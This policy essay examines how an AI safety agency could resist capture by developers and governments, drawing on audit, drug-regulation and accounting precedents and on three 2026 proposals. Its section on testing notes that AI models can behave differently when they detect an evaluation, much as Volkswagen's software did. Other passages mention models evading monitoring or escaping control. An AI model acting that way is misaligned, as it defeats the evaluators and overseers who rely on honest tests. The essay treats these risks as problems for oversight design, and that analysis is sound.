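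Even with balanced chambers, forest owners choose and pay the auditors who inspect them, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. Certification is also voluntary, and the timber industry set up competing labels. An AI agency with perfectly balanced chambers would have the same weaknesses if developers could choose their own evaluators or take their models to a more lenient certifier.

### Information and staff

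Developers hold most of the evidence about their models. A legal right to see records and publish conclusions is the obvious safeguard, but an agency could still find it hard to explain its conclusions if it can't publish the evidence behind them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence might help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material.

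Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to embed evaluators from several organizations in the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Using several organizations would make it harder for one friendly evaluator to control the findings, but Anthropic would be granting the access voluntarily. An agency could go further by showing the full evidence to a few outside reviewers who had no part in the original assessment, though more people would then know confidential information.

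Staff might also treat a company leniently if it could hire them later. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later employed them. But a study of lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, found that those who left for private law firms had generally been tougher in enforcement, perhaps to show their skill. A cooling-off period, during which former staff may not work for companies they oversaw, prevents some favouritism but may deter good recruits.

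The agency could reduce that cost by paying people while they wait. If 20 evaluators earning $300,000 a year left each year, paying each of them half their salary for a year would cost $3 million, or 1% of a $300 million budget.

Disclosing conflicts of interest is easier but less effective. A 2006 study of American drug advisory committees found that at least one member disclosed a conflict at 73% of meetings, but only about 1% of members stood aside. Removing the conflicted members would not have changed the result of any vote, so the conflicts did less harm than one might expect from how common they were. People who evaluate AI companies should disclose their shares and past employers, and should not assess a company in which they have a financial interest.

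### Fees and early drafts

Fees can make a regulator dependent on the companies it oversees, even if nobody offers a bribe. American drug companies pay much of the cost of reviewing their products, and in return the regulator promises to meet deadlines. It negotiates this programme with the companies every five years. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. The European Central Bank instead charges banks according to their size and risk, and the banks cannot bargain over its performance.

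A fee formula doesn't remove an agency's dependence on its largest payer. Suppose an AI agency needs $300 million from twelve developers, and raises half in equal shares and half in proportion to the compute they use. A developer that uses 40% of the compute would pay $12.5 million of the first half and $60 million of the second, for a total of $72.5 million, or 24% of the budget. If that developer stopped paying during a dispute, the agency would have to cut its work. Member states should therefore collect the fees and guarantee the total, and the agency should keep a year's spending in reserve.

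If an AI agency published early drafts to everyone at once, large companies would not get the head start that large banks had in the Basel II negotiations. This would help only if other groups could afford to respond. After the 2008 crisis, members of the European Parliament complained that almost everyone lobbying them on finance represented the industry. Finance Watch, a public-interest group, began work in 2011 with EU funding. An AI agency could fund similar groups, though they might then hesitate to criticize it.

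### Who designs and runs the tests

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognized official emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Researchers at West Virginia University found the higher emissions by driving the cars on ordinary roads. AI models can also behave differently when they detect a test. An agency therefore needs its own engineers, who can write new tests and keep them secret. This is expensive, because the agency must compete with developers for staff and buy enough computing power to run the tests.

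Outside evaluators could do part of the agency's work, but it matters who hires them. In Gujarat, India, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran an experiment at 473 factories. For one group, the regulator assigned auditors at random, a central fund paid them a fixed fee, and other engineers rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The researchers introduced these changes together, so the experiment does not show how much random assignment achieved alone.

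The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a Massachusetts Senate proposal that would have large developers hire independent evaluators every four months. Frequent evaluations are useful, but a developer could replace an evaluator that was too strict. Assigning evaluators at random would fix this at little cost once there were enough qualified ones. With only three or four, a developer could expect to meet each of them again and could try to stay on good terms with them all.

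The agency also needs someone to check its judgment. The International Monetary Fund has had an independent evaluation office since 2001. In 2011 that office blamed "groupthink" and intellectual capture for the Fund's failure to warn of the financial crisis. The review was frank, but it came three years after the crisis. An AI agency's reviewers should examine some decisions every year, without waiting for an accident.

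### Three proposals from developers

Three proposals that developers made in 2026 show that even serious plans can lack these safeguards. The first two concern American law, but an international agency would face the same choices.

| Proposal | Who writes the measure | Who pays | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | The body, at first in consultation with developers | Mostly the industry | The federal government, by means still undecided |
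| Anthropic's draft bill | Evaluators, without an official standard | Developers may pay evaluators | A federal court |
| Perplexity limit | Developers, by agreement | Not specified | Nobody named |

### Hassabis's industry-funded standards body

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American body to test frontier models. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that polices securities brokers. Brokers pay for FINRA and must follow its rules, while the Securities and Exchange Commission approves those rules and can overturn FINRA's punishments.

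Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes a body that would choose benchmarks and decide which models scored highly enough to count as frontier models. Developers would volunteer these models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the American market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he wanted the body running before the end of the year.

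The board would include independent experts and open-source representatives. ChinaTechNews.com's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog* (2026) also lists government and industry members. Fortune (2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the head of its AI division, Mustafa Suleyman, endorsed the idea. Companies may prefer one demanding test to unpredictable government orders, so their support doesn't show that the plan is weak.

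The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares industry funding to credit rating, where companies that issue securities pay for their own ratings. FINRA tries to limit this conflict of interest by giving public members more board seats than industry members, but public members can acquire conflicts too. The article proposes that only neutral sources fund the writing of safety standards, while companies pay for shared testing equipment. This division is sensible because companies have less to gain from influencing the equipment than from influencing how "safe" is defined.

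FINRA's record shows that independence is not enough. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without discovering his huge fraud, partly because he ran it through an advisory business outside their authority. The SEC, a government agency with authority over that business, also missed it. An AI standards body that saw only finished models would similarly be unable to see what happened during training.

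Hassabis expects the body to write its own secret tests eventually. It should have some from the start, because whether testing becomes compulsory will depend on its early results. Developers could still advise on which dangers to look for without seeing the questions.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

In July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted stricter oversight than Hassabis did. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he preferred a federal agency that could block a model's release immediately. The draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October, would make blocking a model much harder.

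*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's conditions for suspending a model. The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend the model. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger to the department. A developer could pay its evaluator, as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

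Paying evaluators the same fee for a good or bad report protects their independence much less than it appears to, because they still want to be hired again. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, notes that evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The bill would not give the Commerce Department the power to set standards to correct this.

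The court would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the bill did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Hashim says the draft has good provisions on security and escaped models, but thinks Anthropic's business interests prevailed.

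Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He described the draft as a translation of existing ideas for a few congressional offices and said it left out some things the company wanted. Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording that would override state laws.

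Anthropic also had a legitimate reason to want a court involved. The Pentagon had punished it that year for refusing contract terms, and a judge had found part of the punishment unlawful. A better bill would let the regulator suspend a model immediately for, say, 14 days, and require a court's approval for anything longer. A mistaken suspension would harm the developer for two weeks, but the public would not have to wait for a trial before a dangerous model was suspended.

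### Limiting capability by perplexity

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published internal measurements and proposed that developers agree on limits they would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI better. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea on 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

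The proposed measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token. For a text of N tokens:

Loss = −(1/N) × the sum of ln(probability the model gave to each correct token)

Perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.

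Companies split text into tokens differently, so their average losses per token are not directly comparable. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If the first company splits the passage into 130 tokens, its average loss is 0.77, and if the second splits it into 160, its average is 0.63. A rule against average losses below 0.70 would stop only the second company. Dividing total loss by the number of characters instead would give both models the same score.

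A bigger problem is that pretraining loss does not capture reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which rewards a model for solving problems. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, gives his example of two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on a general measure of capability, against 149 for o3. The limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first.

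Kaplan also warned that developers could make their loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining, Kaplan added, would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Kaplan would also track capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also gives monitoring and AI's role in building new models at least as much weight as performance scores.

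Perplexity still has some value. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who considers perplexity a much better basis for limits than compute, because developers keep getting more from the same computing power. Perplexity could also serve as an early warning, since a developer knows the model's loss before the second stage of training begins.

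Each company also has an interest in which measure is chosen. On unadjusted scores, Anthropic would appear closer to the limit than OpenAI. Kaplan may still be right, and OpenAI gave competitors useful information by publishing its figures, but developers should not settle the measure among themselves. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

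An agency could fill those gaps by testing every developer's pretrained model on the same secret texts and scoring it per character. It would also test the finished model, and could overrule the developer's figures. Inspectors would need access to the pretrained model, which developers often don't release.

### Powerful states and isolated experts

Keeping companies at a distance can leave an agency open to control by governments. Gadinis (2026) argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that an American regulator would answer to the president, because a June 2026 Supreme Court ruling gave the White House control of every federal agency except the Federal Reserve. Foreign governments would have reason to distrust an international standard that such a regulator controlled.

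Gadinis prefers the system for international accounting standards. In 2001 the board that writes them separated from the profession that paid for it, and its members became full-time and gave up their ties to firms. Since 2009 a group of public authorities has had a veto over appointments but not over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards. Governments have still put pressure on the board. In October 2008 it took only days to change a rule on how banks value their assets, and skipped its usual consultation, after the European Union threatened to write its own exception.

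A large state can gain similar influence through its funding. After the United States announced in January 2025 that it would leave the WHO, the organization cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by 21%. The UN limits each country's contribution to 22% of its regular budget, and an AI agency could set a lower limit. It could also give its director a single fixed term so that no government could offer or refuse reappointment, though this would mean losing good directors when their terms ended.

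An agency can also be so independent of developers that it misunderstands their systems. In the perplexity debate, to take a small example, outsiders could spot the problem with tokens, but Pachocki's and Kaplan's data came from inside their companies. Congress faced a milder version of this problem after it tightened conflict-of-interest rules for drug advisers in 2007. Officials complained that they could not fill committees with qualified people, and Congress relaxed the rules in 2012.

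The agency could borrow engineers from developers for a year at a time and pay their salaries itself. These engineers could build testing tools and explain how training works, but they should not test their employer's models, see a competitor's secrets or vote on rules. Academic researchers with access to the agency's computers could check the engineers' advice.
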